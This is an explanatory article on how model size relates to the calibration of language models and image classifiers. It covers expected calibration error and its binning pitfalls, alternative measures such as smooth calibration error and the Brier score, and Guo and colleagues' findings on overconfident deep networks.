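# How model size affects the calibration of large language models

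## Calibration, confidence and the question of size

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models range from under a hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to hundreds of billions and more, and the larger ones generally answer more questions correctly. In some published measurements, their confidence also becomes more reliable as they grow, while in others it becomes less reliable.

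### What calibration asks of a forecaster

*Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), quotes an explanation of forecasts that used to be on the UK Met Office website. An 80% chance of rain means that, over the long run, it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast. One dry day does not refute the forecast, because calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. The survey also reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of those (53%), so the forecasts in that band were slightly too low.

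For a model that chooses among several answers, confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct. A forecast of a 25% chance of rain is, on this reading, a forecast of a dry day with 75% confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

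where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among the cases where confidence equals $p$, the share of correct answers is also $p$. A model whose average confidence is above its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose average confidence is below it is underconfident. The condition looks only at the answer the model actually picks. As Silva Filho and colleagues point out, this is weaker than requiring the probabilities of all the possible answers to be right.

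A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little about what will happen. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Another announces 50% every day, which is the base rate, or overall frequency of rain. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures this difference by averaging the squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. A forecaster can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Someone who announces 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day always favours the right outcome, but is badly underconfident because they are right 100% of the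 time with only 75% confidence.

A model can be calibrated and still be useless on a multiple-choice test. If the correct letters are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that puts 25% on each letter for every question will be right a quarter of the time with 25% confidence.

Calibration also depends on which cases one counts. Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), uses the same alternating weather but looks only at the odd days. The forecaster who always gives 50% is no longer calibrated, because it rained on all of those days. A language model could likewise be calibrated over a mixed set of questions but overconfident about law and underconfident about arithmetic.

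Calibration guarantees little, but it lets people act on a probability without adjusting it. Suppose a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed case. It is then best to raise the alarm only when the probability of a real case exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. This rule works if cases scored at 0.8 are real 80% of the time. If only half of them are real, the rule will produce far too many false alarms.

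### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". A neural network doing this job first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score of label $k$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

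Doubling all the scores, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the highest probability to 0.87 but doesn't change the answer. If this happens on every question, confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. Two networks can therefore give identical answers and differ greatly in calibration.

Training usually adjusts a model's parameters to reduce log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. Expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, a result that Guo and colleagues cite. For example, if 70% of emails of a certain type are spam, predicting 0.7 for each one gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 0.76 for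 predicting 0.9.

This gives some, but limited, reason to expect models to be calibrated. The result concerns the average over all possible cases, but a network trains on a finite sample, in which each email either is spam or is not. A low loss on that sample does not guarantee good probabilities on other emails.

### The stages of training a language model

A language model is also a classifier. Its labels are tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up text, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict each token from the ones before it, which means reducing its log loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting model a base model. A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

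Fine-tuning is further training on a particular dataset, usually a much smaller one. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a base model on a few thousand film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" to produce a classifier for that one task.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, typically by combining several kinds of fine-tuning. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests and suitable responses. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, notes that the objective here is still to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces outputs, and the developer rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. The reward may reflect human preferences between responses, or an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct.

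The change of objective matters for calibration because log loss scores the model's probabilities, while a reward for correct or well-liked outputs scores only the outputs. Unless the developer builds confidence into the reward, the reward does not require answers given with probability 0.7 to be right 70% of the time.

### Four ways to read a language model's confidence

The obvious measure of an image classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. A language model that answers in words has no single equivalent, so researchers have settled on four main substitutes.

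The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives to each letter. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to one and take the largest as the confidence. Without the letters, the probability of a correct answer would be split among its many phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For free-form answers, researchers have to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use their geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower just because of their length.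 The result partly measures how natural the wording is rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

Another approach, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), has the model evaluate its own answers. The model first writes an answer, then receives a new prompt with the question and this "proposed answer" and must label the answer (A) true or (B) false. The probability it assigns to "(A)" serves as the confidence. This works for answers of any length, including computer code. A language model usually has no explicit way to identify the proposed answer as its own. In a variant, the prompt also includes several other answers that the model produced to the same question, for comparison.

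Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Terranova and colleagues ask a model each question ten times and use the share of runs that gave the most common answer as its confidence, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one. The number directly measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times scores 1.0.

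Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out, either as a number ("73%") or as a phrase such as "probably". Ordinary chatbot users can get this kind of confidence, and it is often the only kind researchers can get from a commercial model whose developer does not release token probabilities. But the number is generated text like any other, and Terranova and colleagues found that models favour multiples of five. Sometimes the model gives no usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) put questions from a sentiment test to Mistral-7B. With one wording of the prompt, they could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of its replies.

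These readings can disagree for the same model. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave five small models a hard test with ten options per question, and the models got 16% to 29% right. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence read from token probabilities on the same questions. On easier tests the difference in calibration mostly shrank and sometimes reversed, so no fixed correction turns one reading into the other. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little to no correlation between stated confidence and token-based measures in two models.

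The same method of measuring confidence can make a model look underconfident or overconfident, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang held the answers of five models on four sets of questions fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probability. Average confidence was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. With the bare question, average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. The probability of a string of words was never meant to be a probability of being correct, but researchers do use it as one, and a statement that a model is overconfident means little unless it specifies how they read the confidence.

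### Weak teachers, strong students and the two questions

A large model's confidence matters in weak-to-strong training, where a less capable model trains a more capable one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tune a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and then fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those imperfect labels. This setup is an analogy for a problem that people expect to face when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. If such a system writes a million lines of complicated code, its human supervisors cannot reliably judge whether the code is safe, and any labels they provide will contain errors. The student may copy its teacher's errors, or it may draw on what it learned in pretraining and do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues warn that the analogy is imperfect,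 because human errors may be easier for future systems to imitate than small models' errors are for today's large models. When student and teacher disagree, a supervisor who cannot check the answer has little evidence about which to trust except the student's confidence. Some training methods also rely on that confidence. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes replacing the teacher's label with the student's own answer on questions that the student can already answer correctly. If the student is overconfident, such a method may train it on its own mistakes.

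Does expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over a model's predictions, rise or fall as models get larger? And does a strong student model inherit the calibration of its weak teacher?

The idea that larger models have higher ECE goes back to Guo and colleagues' 2017 study of image classifiers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) invoke it in their analysis of language models, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they also address the question about teachers and students. Size is relevant to that question because the teacher is normally the smaller model. If size affects calibration, teacher and student would differ in calibration even without weak-to-strong training, and training on the teacher's labels may change the student's calibration from what it would otherwise have been. The form of the labels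 could also matter, because a soft label gives the student the teacher's full probabilities, while a hard label gives only the teacher's chosen answer.

Whether ECE rises or falls with model size depends on how developers trained the model and how researchers measure its confidence. For example, researchers might take a base model's confidence from the probability it assigns to an answer letter, and an assistant's from a figure such as "90%" that it writes after its reply. ECE may then rise with size for one and fall for the other, even when the two are compared at the same parameter counts.

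## How expected calibration error is computed and where it misleads

After choosing how to measure a model's confidence, researchers usually summarize its calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is easy to compute, but two people can get quite different values from the same predictions. A difference in ECE between a small model and a large one may therefore come partly from how ECE was calculated.

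### Exact ECE and the binned estimate

Let $a(p)$ be the accuracy at confidence $p$, meaning the share of correct answers among all the answers the model would give with confidence exactly $p$. Perfect calibration means that $a(p) = p$ for every $p$. Exact ECE is the average size of the departure from this:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|a(\hat{P}) - \hat{P}\right|\,\right],$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the cases the model could meet. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with confidence 0.6 and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

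A finite test rarely allows this calculation. A network's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test may contain a single answer with confidence 0.8137, and that answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore pool answers with similar confidence. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht did so with ten bins in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), and Guo and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals of equal width and compute

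$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose confidence falls in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is their number. The accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those predictions that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The formula weights each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence by the number of predictions in the bin.

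The two papers bin slightly different things. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues worked with yes/no tasks and binned the probability of "yes", so a 25% chance of rain goes into a low bin. Guo and colleagues bin the confidence in the chosen answer, so the same forecast goes into a high bin, as 75% confidence in no rain. The second method ignores the probabilities of the other answers, which can also matter. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a diagnosis system that puts 50% on a benign tumour and 10% on an aggressive cancer, where a doctor would want the 10% to be reliable too.

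### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions with four options each, and a researcher sorts the answers into three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.15 |

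The bins hold two, four and four answers, so binned ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10.

A reliability diagram plots these results with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. This model has points at (0.30, 0.50), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.90, 0.75). With perfect calibration, every point would lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model is underconfident at the left-hand point, which is 0.20 above the diagonal, and overconfident at the right-hand point, which is 0.15 below it. Binned ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Because it ignores the sign of each gap, an ECE of 0.10 could belong to an overconfident model, an underconfident one or, as here, a mixture.

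The basic diagram also omits the size of the bins, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a point based on two answers looks the same as one based on two thousand. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, adds this information in histograms under the curve, one showing the confidences of correct answers and the other those of incorrect answers. A cross marks the model's average confidence and overall accuracy. For the ten answers above, the cross would be at (0.62, 0.60), almost on the diagonal.

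### The number and type of bins

The same ten answers can produce very different ECE values depending on the number of bins. With a single bin, ECE is the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, which is 0.02. With six bins of equal width, it is 0.33, because the middle bin splits into one with two correct answers and one with two wrong ones. If every answer gets its own bin, ECE is 0.44.

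The choice of bins matters even on large tests. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) ranked several recalibration methods, which adjust a model's confidence after training, on one image classifier. The study repeated the ranking with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement averaged only 0.37 for measures with bins of equal width and 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

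Equal-mass bins help because a trained network's confidences tend to cluster near 1. With equal-width bins, one or two bins determine most of the result, and the others hold only a few predictions each.

The way ECE is defined can also change which method ranks best. Nixon and colleagues compared eight recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. Temperature scaling came first under standard ECE, but third when they computed ECE separately for each class of image and averaged the results. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which the number of bins could change which of two models appeared better calibrated. A claim that larger models have higher ECE also ranks models, so it could depend on these choices too.

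### Opposite errors in the same bin

Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out when they fall in the same bin. Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a model gives 450 answers with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all right. With ten bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so binned ECE is 0.003. Exact ECE, computed separately for each confidence value, is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

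Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binned ECE is never higher than exact ECE. Binned ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy within each bin before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. For any set of bins, they construct a case where binned ECE is 0 but exact ECE is at least 0.49.

They also looked for the effect in a real model, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After recalibrating it, they measured its calibration error on 25,000 other images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of the error, which squares the gaps before averaging them, but the pattern was similar for ECE.

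ECE can also miss errors that cancel out between kinds of question. Nixon and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier had an ECE of 0.067 over all classes together and 0.224 when they computed it class by class. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because splitting a test set into a thousand classes leaves few images in each, and small samples push ECE up.

### Upward bias in small samples

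Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with confidence 0.8. On average 16 are right, but on a particular test it could be 14 or 18, and either result produces a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. Over many such tests the gap averages about 0.07, although the model's true ECE is 0. With 2,000 answers it averages about 0.007. Chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel across bins or tests, because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging.

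Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, drew artificial test sets from those curves, and compared the estimated error with the true error set by the curves. Like Kumar and colleagues, they used the root-mean-square version. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because chance can only widen a true gap of 0. If a model is overconfident by 0.30 in some bin, chance narrows the gap about as often as it widens it.

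So the same test adds more to the measured error of a well-calibrated model than to that of a badly calibrated one, which makes the two look more alike than they are. If the models answered different numbers of questions, the bias can also make equally calibrated models look different. Roelofs and colleagues estimated how much data a reliable test needs, using simulated models whose confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

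Using more bins reduces the cancellation between overconfident and underconfident predictions, but it leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which increases the upward bias. Binned ECE can therefore be too high or too low, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. Their own method uses equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they compared which of three recalibration methods scored best under each measure. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and their own method did so for seven.

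An older correction from meteorology estimates the part of each bin's squared gap that is due to chance and subtracts it:

$$\left(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\left(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\right)}{|B_m| - 1}.$$

Kumar and colleagues proved that the corrected estimate of squared calibration error needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $\sqrt{M}$, while the usual estimate needs a number proportional to $M$. They also offer a similar correction for ECE, which worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

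### Low ECE without useful confidence

A model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of 0. Anyone can get this result by replacing all of a model's confidences with that one number, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence tends to be lower when its answers are wrong.

Researchers use a separate metric, often the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), to measure how well a model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as if it assigned confidence at random.

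A classifier can also rank cases almost perfectly and still have a high ECE, because its probabilities are on the wrong scale. One classifier that Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues trained on artificial data reached 99% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00 for separating positive from negative cases, but its ECE was 0.14. Three of the four recalibration methods they tried reduced the ECE to 0.01 or less without changing the accuracy.

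### Why exact ECE jumps

More data and finer bins would remove the estimation errors, but even exact ECE has a flaw. Suppose two inputs are equally likely and their true labels are 0 and 1. For a language model, these could be a question it answers wrongly (0) and one it answers correctly (1), and the prediction is its confidence in each answer.

Suppose a model predicts the probability that the label is 1 for two inputs, one with label 0 and one with label 1. If it predicts 0.5 for both, half of its predictions at 0.5 come true and its ECE is 0. If it instead predicts 0.49 for the input with label 0 and 0.51 for the input with label 1, the accuracy is 0 at 0.49 and 1 at 0.51. Both gaps are 0.49, so ECE is also 0.49. Changing each prediction by 0.01 has raised ECE by 0.49, even though the predictions have improved slightly by moving closer to the correct labels. A change of one millionth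 would raise ECE by almost 0.5.

Binned ECE for these two predictions depends on where the bin boundaries lie. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them, and binned ECE is 0.49. With 15 equal bins, both fall in the central bin, and binned ECE is 0. Błasiok and colleagues, who use this example, note that the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

They also argue that neural networks are often in a similar situation, because a network is likely to give each input a slightly different confidence. If each question has one fixed answer and no two confidences are equal, the accuracy at each confidence is either 0 or 1. Exact ECE is then the average distance between confidence and outcome, as in the worked example, where the ten answers gave 0.44. Such a model has a low exact ECE only if its confidence is close to 1 on correct answers and close to 0 on wrong ones.

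### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far a model's predictions must move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|f(x) - g(x)\right|\,\right],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, and $g$ ranges over all perfectly calibrated predictors for the same inputs. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated predictor says 0.5 for both, so the distance is 0.01.

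*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) relates distance from calibration to ECE. Exact ECE is the distance to one calibrated predictor, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence. In the example, it moves 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1. Distance from calibration also allows neighbouring predictions to merge, so it is never larger than exact ECE.

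This measure never changes by more than the average change in a model's predictions. If the predictions change by 0.01 on average, the calibrated predictor that was nearest before is now at most 0.01 further away, so the distance rises by at most 0.01. It also falls by at most 0.01, because reversing the change could raise it by no more than that.

In Nixon and colleagues' cancellation example, changing all 1,000 confidences to 0.55 would make the model calibrated, and each would move by only 0.03. The binned ECE of 0.003 is a poor estimate of the exact ECE, 0.465, but it correctly indicates that the model is close to a calibrated one. Cancellation is a more serious problem when the bin is wide, because predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 would have to move much further to reach a shared value. Błasiok and colleagues therefore recommend adding the width of the widest bin to binned ECE, and they prove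 that the sum is at least as large as the distance from calibration. With 15 equal-width bins, this adds 0.067.

Confidences can be a short distance from calibration and still mislead people who take them at face value. For example, if answers with 51% confidence are always right, a user who acts only on answers with at least 80% confidence would still reject them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures the most that people can lose by trusting predictions without first correcting them, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is between ECE squared and twice ECE, but a short distance from calibration puts no comparable limit on it.

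ECE can exaggerate how much miscalibration harms a particular user. Hu and Wu describe a case where it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts, so the miscalibration does them no harm.

The distance is also hard to measure in practice, because confidences and outcomes alone do not determine it. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, a model gives confidence 0.375 to half its answers and 0.625 to the other half, and is right half the time in each group. The nearest calibrated predictor may be the one that assigns 0.5 to everything, at a distance of 0.125. But the model could be always right on a tenth of all inputs, where it gives 0.375, and always wrong on another tenth, where it gives 0.625. Moving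 only those two groups to 0.5 makes the predictions calibrated, at an average distance of 0.025. A table of confidences and outcomes would look the same in both cases.

### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error avoids the jump and needs only confidences and outcomes. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(\hat{P})\,(R - \hat{P})\,\right],$$

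where $w$ assigns each confidence level a weight between −1 and 1. The weight may change by no more than the confidence does, so confidences 0.02 apart get weights at most 0.02 apart.

Without that restriction on $w$, the formula gives exact ECE. The formula is largest with a weight of 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which makes every gap count as positive. In the two-input example, this means −1 at 0.49 and 1 at 0.51, for a total of 0.49. With the restriction, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so the result is at most 0.5 × 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.005.

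Gopalan and Hu prove that smooth calibration error changes by at most twice the average change in a model's predictions. The measure is also always within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration compatible with the observed confidences and outcomes.

SmoothECE, a related measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, replaces bins with kernel smoothing. A kernel-smoothed reliability diagram plots a weighted average of outcomes at each confidence, with more weight on outcomes at similar confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* draws its diagrams this way, with a smoothing width of 0.05. In the two-input example, a bell-shaped weighting of that width gives smoothed accuracies of about 0.48 and 0.52, close to the predictions of 0.49 and 0.51. The curve does not jump, because small changes in confidence alter the weights only slightly. The choice of width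 still matters, since a wide kernel hides real differences just as a wide bin does.

The measures respond to the 0.01 change as follows.

| Measure | Both predictions 0.5 | Predictions 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 10 equal bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 15 equal bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | about 0.005 |
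| Brier score | 0.25 | about 0.24 |

### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score needs no bins and does not jump. It measures more than calibration, however, as a standard decomposition shows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{P} - R)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{P} - a(\hat{P}))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a(\hat{P})\,(1 - a(\hat{P}))\right].$$

Lower is better for both terms in the sum. The left term, calibration, is the squared gap between confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. The other term, which Kumar and colleagues call sharpness, is small if the model's confidence levels separate answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong. It is largest, at 0.25, if accuracy is 50% at every confidence level.

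Three hypothetical models each answer 70% of questions correctly. Model A always gives confidence 0.7. Models B and C each have two equal groups of answers, one 90% correct and the other 50% correct. B gives these groups confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and C gives them 1.0 and 0.6.

| Model | ECE | Calibration term | Sharpness term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
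| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

A and B have the same ECE, although only B's confidence helps a user find the doubtful answers. C is overconfident throughout but has a better Brier score than A, because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration could turn C into B by lowering every confidence by 0.1, but it could not turn A into B, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

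For the same reason, the Brier score cannot replace a measure of calibration. A larger model may score better than a smaller one only because it is more accurate. The score's calibration and sharpness terms separate these effects, but estimating them usually requires bins. Without bins, a small change in the predictions can make both terms jump, even though their sum does not. When the two predictions of 0.5 become 0.49 and 0.51, the calibration term rises from 0 to 0.24 and the sharpness term falls from 0.25 to 0.

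*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting sharpness with calibration. Its SmoothECE diagrams, which omit sharpness, made it much harder to choose between two recalibration methods.

### What a comparison across model sizes should report

A fair comparison uses the same questions, prompts, bins and method of reading confidence for every model. It also includes accuracy and average confidence alongside ECE. Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, and the difference between average confidence and accuracy shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. A reliability diagram with a histogram can show whether a small overall difference hides overconfidence in one range and underconfidence in another.

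Interpreting an ECE requires knowing the number of questions and the type of bins. Equal-mass bins are the safer default, and computing ECE with several bin counts shows whether the models' ranking depends on the number of bins. Researchers can estimate the upward bias by keeping each model's confidences and simulating whether each answer is right, so that an answer with confidence 0.8 is right with probability 0.8. The average ECE over many simulations is what a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get on average on a test of that size. If a model's measured ECE is no higher, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

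Differences in ECE between models also need a confidence interval. Kumar and colleagues computed theirs by resampling the test data 1,000 times. To compare two model sizes, a researcher would draw the same questions for both models each time and record the difference in ECE. Resampling measures random variation but does not remove the bias, so it complements the simulation.

An evaluation should include at least one measure that does not depend on bins, such as smooth calibration error or the Brier score. Adding AUROC shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a medical-imaging study, combines equal-mass ECE with the Brier score and its components. Because ECE depends on the binning, the study also reports a calibration slope, estimated by fitting a curve to the outcomes without bins. A slope below 1 indicates probabilities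 that are too extreme. If a larger model has lower ECE with 10 bins but higher ECE with 30, and the bin-free measures differ by less than their uncertainty intervals, the data do not show which size is better calibrated.

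## How larger image classifiers became overconfident

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave reliable probabilities on tasks with two labels. By 2017, image classifiers were much larger and more accurate. When Guo and colleagues tested them, ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10, and it was 0.165 in one large network.

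### A small network and a large one

Guo and colleagues compared that network, a ResNet with 110 layers, with a 5-layer LeNet. Both are convolutional networks, which find patterns by sliding small filters across an image. LeNet dates from 1998, and ResNet is a newer design that makes very deep networks practical. They trained both on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny colour photographs in 100 categories, and tested them on 10,000 other images.

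LeNet misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 0.049. The ResNet misclassified only 27.8%, but its ECE was more than three times as high. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was far above its own accuracy. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) quote an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72% for a Wide ResNet, another large network from the same experiments. This gap of 15 percentage points matches the network's ECE (0.150), so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

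LeNet and the ResNet differ in design as well as size, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether size caused the difference in calibration. The gap was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, with an ECE of 0.030 for LeNet and 0.046 for the ResNet.

### Depth, width and regularization

Guo and colleagues therefore varied one feature of a ResNet at a time, again on CIFAR-100. In one experiment they added layers while keeping 64 filters per layer. In another they kept 14 layers and widened the network by adding filters. ECE grew substantially in both, even where the larger networks made fewer mistakes. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

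Two other changes in training affected ECE. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a 6-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but raised ECE, regardless of the other training settings. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss, and by 2017 developers were using much less of it than before. In the 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay kept lowering ECE well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

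Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". Their experiment changed only the depth, so it is a fair test of whether depth affects ECE for this kind of network on this dataset, and ECE rose with depth. But a deeper network also fits its training images better and makes different mistakes, and the experiment does not show which of these changes raises ECE.

### How log loss rewards too much confidence

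The proposed explanation is that training can keep raising a network's confidence even after it classifies every training image correctly. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and call the difference between its two raw scores the lead. A lead of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. When no training errors remain, the log loss is still above zero, and it can keep falling only if the leads keep growing.

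The table follows an invented network that has reached this point. For simplicity, its lead is the same on every image, and its test error falls slightly as training continues.

| Lead | Confidence | Training log loss | Test error | Test log loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 9% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8% | 0.64 | 0.08 |

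When the network answers wrongly, its log loss is roughly the gap between the logits of the answer it chose and the correct one. As this gap grows, the remaining test errors add more and more loss. Test log loss nearly doubles even though the network makes fewer mistakes.

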